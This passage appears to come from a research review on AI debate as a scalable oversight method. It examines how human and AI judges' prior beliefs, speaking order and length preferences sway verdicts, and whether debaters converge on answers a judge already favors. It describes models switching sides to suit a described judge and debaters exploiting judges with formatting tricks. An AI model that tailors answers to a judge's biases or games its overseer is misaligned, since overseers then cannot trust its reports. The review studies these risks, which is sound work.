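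The detective debates suggest that judges can pay attention to evidence and still be swayed by style. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But when one side had used a trick, the judges who cited physical evidence chose that side 69% of the time, at least as often as the others did. These groups were small, and most of the references to physical evidence concerned the two easier stories. The results fit a judge who considers style in addition to evidence, not in place of it. With such a judge, a trick's effects are more likely to cancel out when both sides use it. Researchers would need to compare accuracy when both sides use a trick with accuracy when neither does to find out whether most judges are like this.

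## Whether debate moves a judge off a favored answer

When debaters are assigned sides, the one with the right answer gains by attacking a judge's false belief, but it is unclear whether the attack works. Researchers have tested this by asking judges what they believe before and after a debate. Human judges gave up a fair number of mistaken beliefs, especially loosely held ones. The results for AI judges are much less consistent.

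### Beliefs about unfamiliar technology

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the most direct test with people. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each development, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer. Someone who accepts the false general statement is more likely to prefer the false answers.

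Participants first chose between the two general statements. The researchers used this choice to group them by whether their general belief was true or false, and where one group was much larger, they randomly dropped some of its members. Each participant then answered one of the narrower questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they answered the same question again. Each participant judged only one debate.

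| General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Both groups | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |

The overall gain is statistically significant, but neither group's gain is significant on its own. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while 4 (11%) of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it.

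A false general belief did not make people noticeably harder to correct. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group: 13 of 36 among people with the false belief and 6 of 18 among the others. The false belief mainly meant that more people started out wrong. But the experiment had so few people that it could easily have missed a real difference.

The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive than its gain, because with 92 judges it is not reliably better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start lower than the consultancy group, which was right 51.3% of the time before its sessions and 48.8% after them. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone could explain the difference between the two groups' final scores. The counts of judges who changed their minds are firmer evidence, because they come from comparing each judge's answers before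 and after the sessions.

Comparing debate with consultancy, which has no opponent, also shows what the opponent contributed. In consultancy, 16 of the 39 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, but 18 of the 41 who started out right switched to the wrong one. People often followed the consultant, who argued for a false answer as often as for a true one. People's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, more than in debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

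Comparing the two groups gives separate estimates of the judges' answer bias and the effect of the evidence. If the groups lean equally far in opposite directions and respond to evidence in the same way, then on the log-odds scale, half the difference between their results is the bias, and the average is the effect of the evidence.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of a right answer, true general belief | 0.48 | 0.86 |
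| Log-odds of a right answer, false general belief | −1.39 | −0.22 |
| Estimated evidence for the truth | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| Estimated answer bias | 0.93 | 0.54 |

On this estimate, debate strengthened the evidence for the truth and reduced the bias, but did not remove it. The groups are too small for a reliable estimate of how much the bias fell.

### What the debaters knew and had to say

Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' beliefs but did not disclose them to the debaters. The debater with the true answer therefore couldn't address a particular judge's misconception, and the opponent couldn't appeal to it. Knowing those beliefs might help either side, so the result doesn't show how judges would fare against debaters who knew them.

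The rules did bring the general beliefs into the open, because one debater had to argue throughout from the true general statement and the other from the false one. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, one side began with Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. The other argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who doubted that such aircraft existed could see that the dispute depended on whether they did. Without the rule, the debaters might never have raised the misconception.

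The researchers also tested whether a correction spreads to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. For example, after the debate about American policy, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. They were about as accurate as the people who answered the debated question, so the benefit may carry over, but this result is also not reliably better than guessing.

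Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people have weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion. Before the debate, participants with the false general belief rated their confidence in their answer at about 61 out of 100. People who were less confident than average seemed to gain about 4 percentage points more from debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because participants were unsure of their answers to begin with, the study is a mild test of whether argument can overcome an answer bias.

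### Contested claims and confident judges

A harder test uses beliefs that people care about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. From a survey of 650 people, they selected as judges 34 with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it over three rounds, and the judge could question them. The debaters could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judge couldn't look up either.

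| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and skeptics by about 7 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues emphasize different figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, which are how much more accurate judges were with debate than with consultancy. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made skeptics more accurate.

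The comparison with consultancy also favors debate because the debate judges were more practiced and probably more careful. All 68 participants took part in consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This matters less when measuring how judges changed over the course of a debate, although careful judges may also be easier to correct by argument.

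Dividing judges into mainstream and skeptical groups reveals little about answer bias, because the two groups started out almost equally accurate. A judge's general outlook is a poor guide to their answer on many of the claims. For example, someone who strongly supports masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. A judge's first answer to a claim, and their confidence in it, are better measures of how strongly they favored an answer before the debate.

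Judges often changed their answers when they heard from only one consultant. When the consultant argued for the truth to a judge who was wrong, the judge switched 75% of the time. When the consultant argued for a falsehood to a judge who was right, the judge switched 51% of the time. The published percentages imply that debate corrected about 45% of wrong answers and lost about 15% of right ones. Adding an opponent thus makes judges less likely to correct a wrong answer, but it reduces their chance of abandoning a right one even more.

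The results most relevant to strong biases are those grouped by the judge's starting confidence. The table's accuracy before debate is calculated from the other three figures in each row.

| Confidence before the debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 11.8% | about 57% | 76.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 20.2% | about 56% | 66.7% |
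| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 13.1% | about 70% | 70.7% |

Judges who started with strong confidence gained about one point, so nearly all of the average gain came from judges who were less sure. Debate corrected a third of the confident judges' wrong answers, but these judges were more often right to begin with, and the right answers they gave up almost offset the corrections. A lone consultant corrected 41.9% of their wrong answers, although the difference from debate could be due to chance.

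Rahman and colleagues also tested whether debaters do better when they know what the judge believes. They gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they didn't. The small difference may mean that both debaters used the information equally well, or that neither used it much. The researchers didn't train the debaters to persuade, so the experiment provides little evidence about how debaters could learn to use a judge's profile.

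In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) studied debates on public online forums and found that readers' prior beliefs, as reflected in their political and religious ideology, played a larger role in persuasion than the debaters' use of language. This suggests that readers' beliefs may decide many verdicts when both debaters write equally well.

Argument may still affect such readers. Suppose half the readers lean toward a debater by 2 in log-odds, half lean against by 2, and making the better case shifts every reader toward the debater by 1. Ideology then predicts the verdicts better than the quality of the case does, yet the better case raises the debater's chance with a hostile reader from 12% to 27%. To learn how far argument moves people, researchers have to compare the same readers' views before and after the debate.

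### When the judge knows the AI's own answer

A judge may favor an answer just because a capable AI system gave it. In the human debate experiments described so far, the judges didn't know which answer the debaters' model would have given if asked directly, but a supervisor checking an AI system's work usually knows the system's answer. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*, starting from an earlier result that seemed encouraging.

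In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. One explanation was that people questioned the model and caught its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts for the factual exam questions. People sent fewer messages in conversations that ended in a right answer (4.5 on average) than in those that ended in a wrong one (5.6), and they did best when they didn't consult the model at all.

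This pattern fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and accepting the model's answer when you don't. This strategy beats either the person or the model alone, without anyone checking the model's reasoning, but it stops working as supervision once the model knows more than the person about everything. The transcripts can't prove that people used it, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes. On a second task, with questions about long stories that participants didn't have time to finish, conversation length made no difference.

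The researchers then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers while talking with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half the participants also read a short argument for each answer, which amounts to a debate with one speech per side.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People talking with the model | 69% |
| People talking with the model and reading both arguments | 73% |
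| The model alone | 75% |

People who didn't see the arguments did significantly worse than the model they were supposed to check. Seeing the arguments helped them do about as well as the model, but they still gained nothing over accepting its answers. Neither side could rebut the other, so this tests only the weakest form of debate.

In the second experiment, which had no debate, 106 people each received 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes on online research. One group also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to investigate. Participants with suggestions were right 73% of the time, those without them 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%.

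Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict it. Part of this increase is reasonable, because 20 minutes of searching would expose some wrong answers. Finding no contradiction is therefore evidence that the answer is right, though only weak evidence in specialist fields where a layperson may not recognize a contradiction. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

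Trusting a model that is right three times out of four is reasonable, unlike believing that supersonic aircraft never existed. But that trust still makes it harder for a debater to show that a particular answer is one of the model's mistakes. An opposing debater might help, because people searching alone in the experiment often failed to find the information that contradicted GPT-4's wrong answers, and an opponent would have a reason to show it to them. Researchers could test this by telling judges the model's answer before a full debate with rebuttals.

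### AI judges with instilled beliefs

AI judges posed a different problem for Carro and colleagues because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. The researchers first had five commercial models judge the debates with their existing beliefs, then repeated the test with instructions that gave the judge either the true or the false general belief. The table shows how often each judge was right before and after debate.

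| Judge | Its own beliefs | Instructed to hold the true belief | Instructed to hold the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

When judges used their own beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, but the decline was just short of significant. These judges were right at least 84% of the time before the debate, so there were far more right answers that debate could overturn than mistakes it could correct.

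When the judges were instructed to hold the false belief, debate corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-4o's answers but made GPT-5.2 wrong more often, even though GPT-5.2 had gained the most from debate when judging with its own beliefs. Debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 11 points under the false instructions and raised it by 13 points under the true ones. These changes nearly cancel out in its average accuracy, which rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%.

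Claude Sonnet 4 shows a similar pattern, though its changes in debate are too small to be reliable. A lone consultant had the opposite effect, moving it toward the consultant's side whether its own belief was true or false. It rose from 11% to 21% when its belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when its belief was true. The two opposing speeches in a debate may have given it enough support to keep its existing belief.

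These results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they revise beliefs. The researchers asked each judge to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that stays with the false answer may therefore be following the instruction to take that perspective. Even GPT-4o, which moved toward the truth from both starting points, kept its lean toward the assigned belief. Calculated as for the human judges, that lean was about 1.9 before debate and 2.0 afterwards. Evidence from the debate outweighed the instruction in some cases, but didn't reduce the instruction's effect.

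Three smaller open models, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, all became less accurate judges after debate when they started from their own beliefs, although only the decline for Google's Gemma, from 72% to 48%, was statistically significant. Much of the decline came from order bias. Meta's Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 42% when it came second, so the order of the arguments can affect such a judge more than anything a debater says about the judge's beliefs.

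### A tendency to accept solutions

AI judges also have biases that nobody instructed them to have. In Elasky and colleagues' programming and logic experiments, several judges accepted a stronger model's solution too readily. This is an answer bias toward "correct". It matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the faulty reasoning. When the stronger model could defend its solution unopposed, judges became more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

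As noted earlier, adding a critic reduced wrongly accepted solutions in three of the five pairings of models. Elasky and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted a solution when it saw the solution alone and when it also saw the critic's opening statement. Comparing these rates shows whether the critic supplied evidence or just made the judge more suspicious.

| Judge | Change in accepting right solutions | Change in accepting wrong solutions |
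|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 points | −35.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +33.3 points | +8.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.4 points | −0.6 points |

With Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash as judges, the critic lowered acceptance of wrong solutions, while acceptance of right ones held steady or rose. Claude Opus 4.5 started with the opposite bias and rejected too many right solutions, and the critic mainly led it to accept more of them. The critic therefore corrected judges that erred in either direction, whereas a critic that only made judges suspicious would have lowered acceptance of right and wrong solutions alike.

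The three judges that improved, however, became only about as accurate as the critic, which suggests that they largely adopted its verdict. Most of the critic's own mistakes were failures to object to wrong solutions, so it shared the bias toward "correct", and a weaker form of that bias survived in the judges.

The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so the experiment did not test assigned sides. A critic assigned to object would object to every solution, so the judge could not adopt its verdict without rejecting them all and would have to work out which objections were sound. The experiment shows that good advice can correct a judge's leaning, which is easier than correcting it through two advocates who never concede.

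Using a better judge produced much of the improvement that debate did. Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a larger model from the same family and scored how well each judge recognized both right and wrong solutions, with 1 as a perfect score. Under consultancy, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.81. Under debate, it rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, so debate's lead shrank from about 14 points to 3. If a bias comes from the judge's inability to check a solution, a more capable judge may remove it without debate. A bias that comes from a false belief about the world may be harder to remove, since a capable judge can hold false beliefs too.

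### Figures that would separate weak biases from strong ones

A rise in average accuracy shows that some mistaken judges changed their minds, but not which ones. Suppose the evidence favors the truth by 1, and that half the judges lean toward the wrong answer by 1 and the other half by 4. The table gives each group's chance of a correct verdict if debate leaves both biases unchanged, removes only the weaker one, or reduces both by 40%.

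| Effect of debate on the bias | Judges who lean by 1 | Judges who lean by 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 27% |
| Removes the weak bias only | 73% | 5% | 39% |
| Reduces both by 40% | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The last two rows have almost the same average, but debate helps the strongly biased judges only in the last row. Reporting just the rise from 27% to about 40% would not distinguish the two cases.

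The most useful figures are the shares of wrong answers that debate corrects and of right answers that it overturns at each level of the judge's starting confidence. Rahman and colleagues come closest to reporting these, and their results look more like the row in which only the weak bias disappears. But their top confidence category runs from 70 to 100, so it combines judges who are fairly sure with judges who are certain. Their percentages imply that the judge started out wrong in only about 70 of the debates in this category. To estimate a correction rate of about one third to within five percentage points, researchers would need around 340 such debates, or more than 2,000 in all if confident mistakes are as common as they were in this study.

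Stated confidence is an imperfect measure of how firmly someone holds a belief. Some people who report a confidence of 95 would report 75 if asked again a minute later, so a debate could seem to have moved them when it had no effect. A comparison group that answers twice without reading anything would show how much of the change occurs without a debate.

Accuracy on the worst questions also matters. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued over fixed statements, so the results apply to ordinary questions, not those on which a judge is easiest to mislead. The experiment spread 92 judges over as many as 100 questions, so it can't identify any question on which nearly everyone stays wrong. To find such questions, many judges would have to answer the same question and then judge debates in which both sides know what most people wrongly believe.

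In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of people with a false general belief rose from 20% to 44%. That is a large correction, but they still chose the false answer 56% of the time, so a debater who could choose sides before such a judge would win more often by defending the false answer.

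## Whether debaters pick the answer the judge already favors

If the earlier argument is right, two debaters who choose their own answers will both give the one the judge favors, even when it is false, as long as no argument can overcome the judge's preference. A full test would train two debaters who are free to choose their answers, using a judge known to favor some wrong ones. None of the language model experiments discussed here does all of this, but several do part of it.

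### Choosing a side for a described judge

In 2025, Carro and colleagues let debaters choose a side after reading a description of the judge. They first asked four models 300 questions, several times each, and took each model's most common answer to a question as its belief. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions had no agreed answer, and most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

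For each question, the researchers wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. If a model had put duty ahead of revenge, for example, the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. For comparison, they also asked without describing the judge.

The four models rarely abandoned their own belief without the description, and all of them did so much more often with it. The difference was significant (p < 0.0001) whether the model expected a debate or a consultancy. Expecting an opponent had no consistent effect. The two OpenAI models switched more often before a debate, while Claude and Gemini switched more often before a consultancy, where nobody would challenge them.

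These results support the first step of the prediction, that a debater adapts its answer to the judge it expects. They don't show that two debaters converge, because only one debater chose its answer and the researchers assigned its opponent the other side. The researchers also stated the goal and the judge's character in the instructions, whereas in training the models would discover the judge's preferences from verdicts.

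The lack of correct answers is a more serious limit. Convergence on the judge's view is a problem when debaters give up a true answer for a false one. On a dilemma without an agreed answer, nobody can tell whether a debater who switched to the judge's side moved toward the truth, or whether the verdicts became less accurate. A model might also be less willing to switch on a question where it could prove its answer.

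### Whether switching helped

The judge in these debates was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. The researchers told it to be objective and did not ask it to play the character they had described to the debaters, so the debaters were adapting to preferences the judge didn't have. Switching probably lost them votes, because all four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed.

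Carro and colleagues take this advantage as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge favored the same positions as the debaters. In the simultaneous debates, each of the six pairs of models debated all 145 questions, with each model arguing both sides. Only 185 of these 870 contests had a winner. The rest were ties, most likely because the same position won whichever model defended it. Some questions also had an answer that most people would accept, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have, and the debaters and judge would tend to agree on those.

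The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-5 compare arguments the same model had made for each side of a question. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Those arguments were for the side that lost more often, which is what an answer bias in the judge would produce. This evidence is indirect, since GPT-5 read single arguments outside their debates and may have rewarded elaborate writing.

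### What a model answers when it isn't trying to win

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues looked at the answers a model gives when nobody describes a judge. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 questions with two options and treated its direct answer as its choice of side. They then reused debates with assigned sides, counting the debater who had defended the model's answer as the one who chose.

The model chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of those without a text and 71% of those with images. In consultancy, weak judges tended to accept its choice whether right or wrong. In debate, they rejected its wrong choices much more often but also accepted its right choices somewhat less often.

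Overall, judges were no more accurate in these debates than in the consultancies, and weaker judges were less accurate. Debate can still give the better training signal. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the model is right 84% of the time.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right choice | 95% | 85% |
| Judge accepts a wrong choice | 90% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 81% | 79% |
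| Model's gain from choosing correctly | 5 points | 35 points |

A judge who agrees with a model that is usually right will be accurate, but the model learns almost nothing because it gets nearly the same reward for its mistakes as for its correct answers.

Debate offered protection because an opponent had to defend the other option, so the right answer had an advocate even when the model chose wrongly. If both debaters had been free to choose, two copies of Gemini would presumably have made the same mistake, and nobody would have argued for the right answer. The model's high rate of right choices is also weak evidence about convergence, because the model was answering a question and not trying to win.

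Some of the judges' errors suggest how a debater rewarded for winning could learn to give up a right answer, since it can argue well for that answer and still lose. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates in which their strongest judge reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

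### Answers learned from verdicts

The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics in 2026 comes closer to a real test, because it chose its own answers and learned from the judge's verdicts. With a critic, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, while the judge alone could solve about 67%. The solver had therefore not simply learned to reproduce the judge's answers, because it must have been right on some problems that the judge would have got wrong, making up at least about 8% of all the new problems.

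In another run, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to about the same peak as before. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. The solver's accuracy also recovered with a weaker judge, even when the critic was told to mislead.

However, these wrong answers were not the judge's favorites. A judge who can't solve a problem often has no particular answer in mind and can still check the steps of a solution. The prediction concerns a judge who starts with a favorite answer and keeps it despite good arguments.

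A further experiment suggests that judges can be hard to persuade even on mathematics. The researchers used the known answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

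### When both debaters give the same answer

If debaters converge on the same answer, training may lose the signal that could correct them. They can still compete to defend that answer well, but neither gains by finding its flaws. Debaters can converge long before their answers are good, since copies of one system will often agree from the start.

AI safety researchers have discussed several replies to this objection:

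- **Keep exploring.** Agreement earns only a tie, so a learning system still has a reason to look for an answer that wins.
- **Discard agreements.** Researchers can sample again until the debaters differ. If they move to a new question each time, the debaters get no training on the questions where they agree. If they stay on the same question, a different answer may take very many attempts, and most of the alternatives will be worse.
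- **Reward varied answers early in training.** The reward then shrinks as training continues.
- **Sample disagreements more often.** Each one counts for less, so that the averages stay correct.

The last two would probably help with debaters who agree too early, but it is less clear that they help when the judge would still reject the better answer.

In the earlier example, the evidence favors B by 1.0 and the judge leans toward A by 2.0. If no argument reduces the bias, a debater who answers B instead of A lowers its chance of winning by 23 percentage points, whatever the opponent answers. If the debaters have an argument that removes 1.5 of the bias, answering B raises the chance by 12 points.

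A common way to reward variety is an entropy bonus, which is largest when a debater gives all answers equally often and zero when it always gives the same one. With two possible answers, the debater's best strategy is then

*odds of answering B = e^(advantage of B / weight of the bonus)*

where the advantage of B is −0.23 without the argument and 0.12 with it. The table shows how often a debater answers B as the bonus shrinks.

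| Weight of the bonus | No argument reduces the bias | Argument removes 1.5 of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 92% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Early in training, the bonus gives debaters practice at defending B, and they may discover an argument that makes B the likelier winner. If they do, they keep answering B after the bonus is removed, but if there is no such argument, they stop. A permanent bonus would keep some debaters answering B whether or not it is right, because the bonus rewards them for varying their answers.

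Sampling disagreements more often has the same limit. Suppose the debaters disagree in 2% of debates, and researchers raise this to 50% while giving each disagreement one twenty-fifth of its usual weight. This gives them a more precise estimate of how often B beats A. But B loses 73% of the time with this judge, so the added precision only confirms that A is the better choice.

A more radical suggestion is that the debaters answer different questions and the judge decides who defended their answer better. This restores the incentive to correct the judge, because a debater answering a different question has good reason to attack A. But the judge has to compare arguments on unrelated subjects, and if the attack removes less than 1.0 of the bias, A is still the safer answer.

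### What assigned sides restore and what they cost

Assigning sides gives B an advocate, whatever the judge thinks of B. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) points out that people often set up debates this way even when neither debater has a stake in the matter, because they expect the right side to have more and better arguments.

A debater assigned to B gains from any argument that makes B more likely to win, even if A remains the favorite. A debater free to choose either answer would have no reason to make such an argument. These partial corrections can matter in practice, since an assigned advocate brought 35% of mistaken people to the right answer in a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues.

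The drawback is that, when one answer is right and the other wrong, one debater in every debate earns its reward by defending the wrong one. The instructions in that 2026 experiment forbade debaters to concede or abandon their statement. If the same rule applies during training, every win for the false side reinforces whatever argument produced it, and with the biased judge in the example, the false side starts out winning 73% of the time. Carro and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that deception takes people less effort with practice, and that nobody knows how far this applies to AI systems.

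Training a model only to defend assigned answers also doesn't teach it which answer to give, so the user can't skip the debate. They must rely on the judge or find the answer some other way. Someone also has to supply the options. If the right answer is "it depends" and neither option allows for that, both debaters have to defend a wrong answer.

Letting a solver choose its answer and assigning a critic to oppose it shifts this problem to the critic. Once the solver is right about 75% of the time, a critic that always argues "incorrect" is wrong equally often, and more often as the solver improves. Telling the critic to be honest doesn't fix this. After training, the critics that Kenton and colleagues had told to confirm correct solutions behaved just like those told to make the strongest case against every solution.

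One remedy is to let the critic agree without losing, but in preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training without a critic. Elasky and colleagues had more success with a critic that could agree, but they didn't train it. On programming problems, they also tried replacing the critic with a second consultant, which didn't help as much as debate in the cases where debate had helped. A second speaker is useful if it checks the answer independently, but if it makes the same mistake as the first, the judge hears no one oppose the wrong answer, just as if two debaters had freely chosen it.

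## Rules that address each kind of bias

Assigning sides gives every answer an advocate, but it doesn't help an advocate when the judge prefers the first speaker or the longer speech. Other rule changes can help, though most address only one kind of bias. Order bias is the easiest to deal with, because the organizers set the speaking order.

### Speaking order

Irving and colleagues expected that either the first or the second speaker might have an advantage. Organizers can measure this advantage by counting how often the first speaker wins, and their 2018 proposal includes three ways to remove it.

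One rule is to have debaters write their statements at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds. This prevents the second speaker from answering a statement before the first speaker can defend it. The game may be noisier and harder to learn, since a debater has to prepare for several things the opponent might say. The judge also still reads one statement before the other. In 2026 Carro and colleagues used simultaneous statements, but their Llama judge was right about twice as often when the true side came first on the page.

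Another rule is to hold two debates with the places swapped and ask the judge who did better overall. This gives both debaters the same opportunities, but it gives the judge twice as much to read and makes the judge less responsive to the evidence. In the earlier example, with a lean of 2 toward the first speaker, A won 61% of the time instead of 73%.

The third remedy, a handicap, avoids this loss. In Go, the second player receives 6.5 extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. With the same judge, organizers could subtract 2 from the first speaker's log-odds, and A would then have a 73% chance of winning whether A spoke first or second. But this requires a graded score, and Irving and colleagues weren't sure how to ask people for one. They note that repeated yes-or-no verdicts can serve as a score if the judge is inconsistent enough. This judge is too consistent for that.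 When A speaks first, A wins 95% of single verdicts, so eight verdicts in a row would all go to A about two-thirds of the time, and in those cases organizers couldn't tell how far ahead A was.

A handicap could also offset a bias toward a role, such as critic. In the earlier example, a critic's style lead of 2 cut the solver's reward for being right from 46 percentage points to 22. Subtracting 2 from the critic's score would restore the reward to 46 points. The right handicap is hard to choose, though, because a critic that learns to exploit the judge gains a larger lead as training goes on. Organizers would have to keep raising the handicap, and if they raised it whenever the critic won more often, they would also penalize a critic that had learned to find more real errors.

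None of these remedies affects an answer bias. Suppose the evidence favors B by 1, and the judge leans by 2 toward answer A and by 1 toward whoever speaks first. A wins 88% of the time when its advocate speaks first and 50% when its advocate speaks second. Averaging the two orders gives 69%, although A should win 27% of the time on the evidence alone.

Randomly assigning advocates to sides also fails to correct a judge's bias toward one side. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tested AI models as judges of legal cases. They randomized which advocate appeared on each side and repeated the procedure 24,000 times. This makes the comparison between advocates fair, because any preference for one advocate must then come from the form or content of the arguments. But a model that prefers one side of a case will keep ruling for that side.

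### Word limits

The most direct remedy for a style bias is to restrict the style. Kenton and colleagues did this with the word limits described earlier, which they enforced by reducing the model's reward in proportion to any excess. Rebuttals had a limit too, but the solver's original solution did not.

A length limit also leaves less room to explain subtle errors, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the judge favors length. Suppose the evidence for a right solution has a strength of 1.0. The evidence against a wrong one has a strength of 2.0 if the critic can explain the error fully, but only 0.5 if the critic has to be brief. With a limit, the critic gains nothing from length.

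| Rule | Critic's gain from length | Judge accepts a right solution | Judge accepts a wrong solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 12% | 1% | 11 points |
| No limit | 1 | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| Word limit | 0 | 73% | 38% | 35 points |

A length limit triples the solver's reward for being right when the judge is easily impressed by length, even though it hides most of the critic's explanation. When the judge is only slightly impressed by length, the limit does harm. Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to study less restrictive ways of balancing the game in further work.

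Rules about form can also reduce accuracy on the task. In training without a critic, the same researchers told the solver to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than without the rule and then fell quickly. They suspect that following the format took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics.

A word limit also doesn't stop debaters from using other tricks. Critics limited to 150 words turned to bold type and emphatic language. Organizers could strip the formatting, but they can only ban tricks they know about. A penalty for misleading statements covers more tricks, but it depends on the judge recognizing a trick once the opponent has exposed it.

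### Scoring the change in the judge's belief

Organizers could in principle give a handicap to the judge's favorite answer, but they would need to know how strongly the judge favors it on each question. They can find out by asking before the debate. In an Oxford-style debate, the audience votes before and after the speeches, and the side that has gained more support wins. Applied to a single judge who states a probability, the rule is

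*A's reward = judge's final belief in A − judge's starting belief in A*

and B's reward is the negative of A's, so the game remains zero-sum.

When sides are assigned, subtracting the judge's starting belief from the reward doesn't change how the debaters should argue. The judge states that belief before anyone speaks, so the subtraction takes the same amount from A's reward whatever A says, and the best argument is still the one that raises the final belief most. B's advocate already had a full incentive to attack the judge's bias without this rule. The rule may still make training steadier, because a debater no longer loses reward just for drawing the unpopular side.

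When debaters can choose which answer to give, their best choice can depend on whether the rule rewards the judge's final belief or the change in that belief. The judge in the earlier example, who leans toward A by 2.0 when the evidence favors B by 1.0, starts out 88% confident in A and ends at 73%. If the reward is the final belief, A is the better choice. If the reward is the change, a debater who answers B gains 15 percentage points at the expense of one who answers A. Both debaters therefore give B, the right answer, even though no argument has overcome the judge's bias.

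But the same numbers could describe a judge who is right. Suppose the judge's initial confidence in A comes from good evidence outside the debate, and the debate's more convincing arguments favor B. The judge sensibly ends at 73% for A, yet both debaters now do better to give B, because the rule removes the judge's entire starting belief from the reward, including the part based on good evidence.

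Carro and colleagues did not use this rule, but their 2026 results show how it would have rewarded each side on average.

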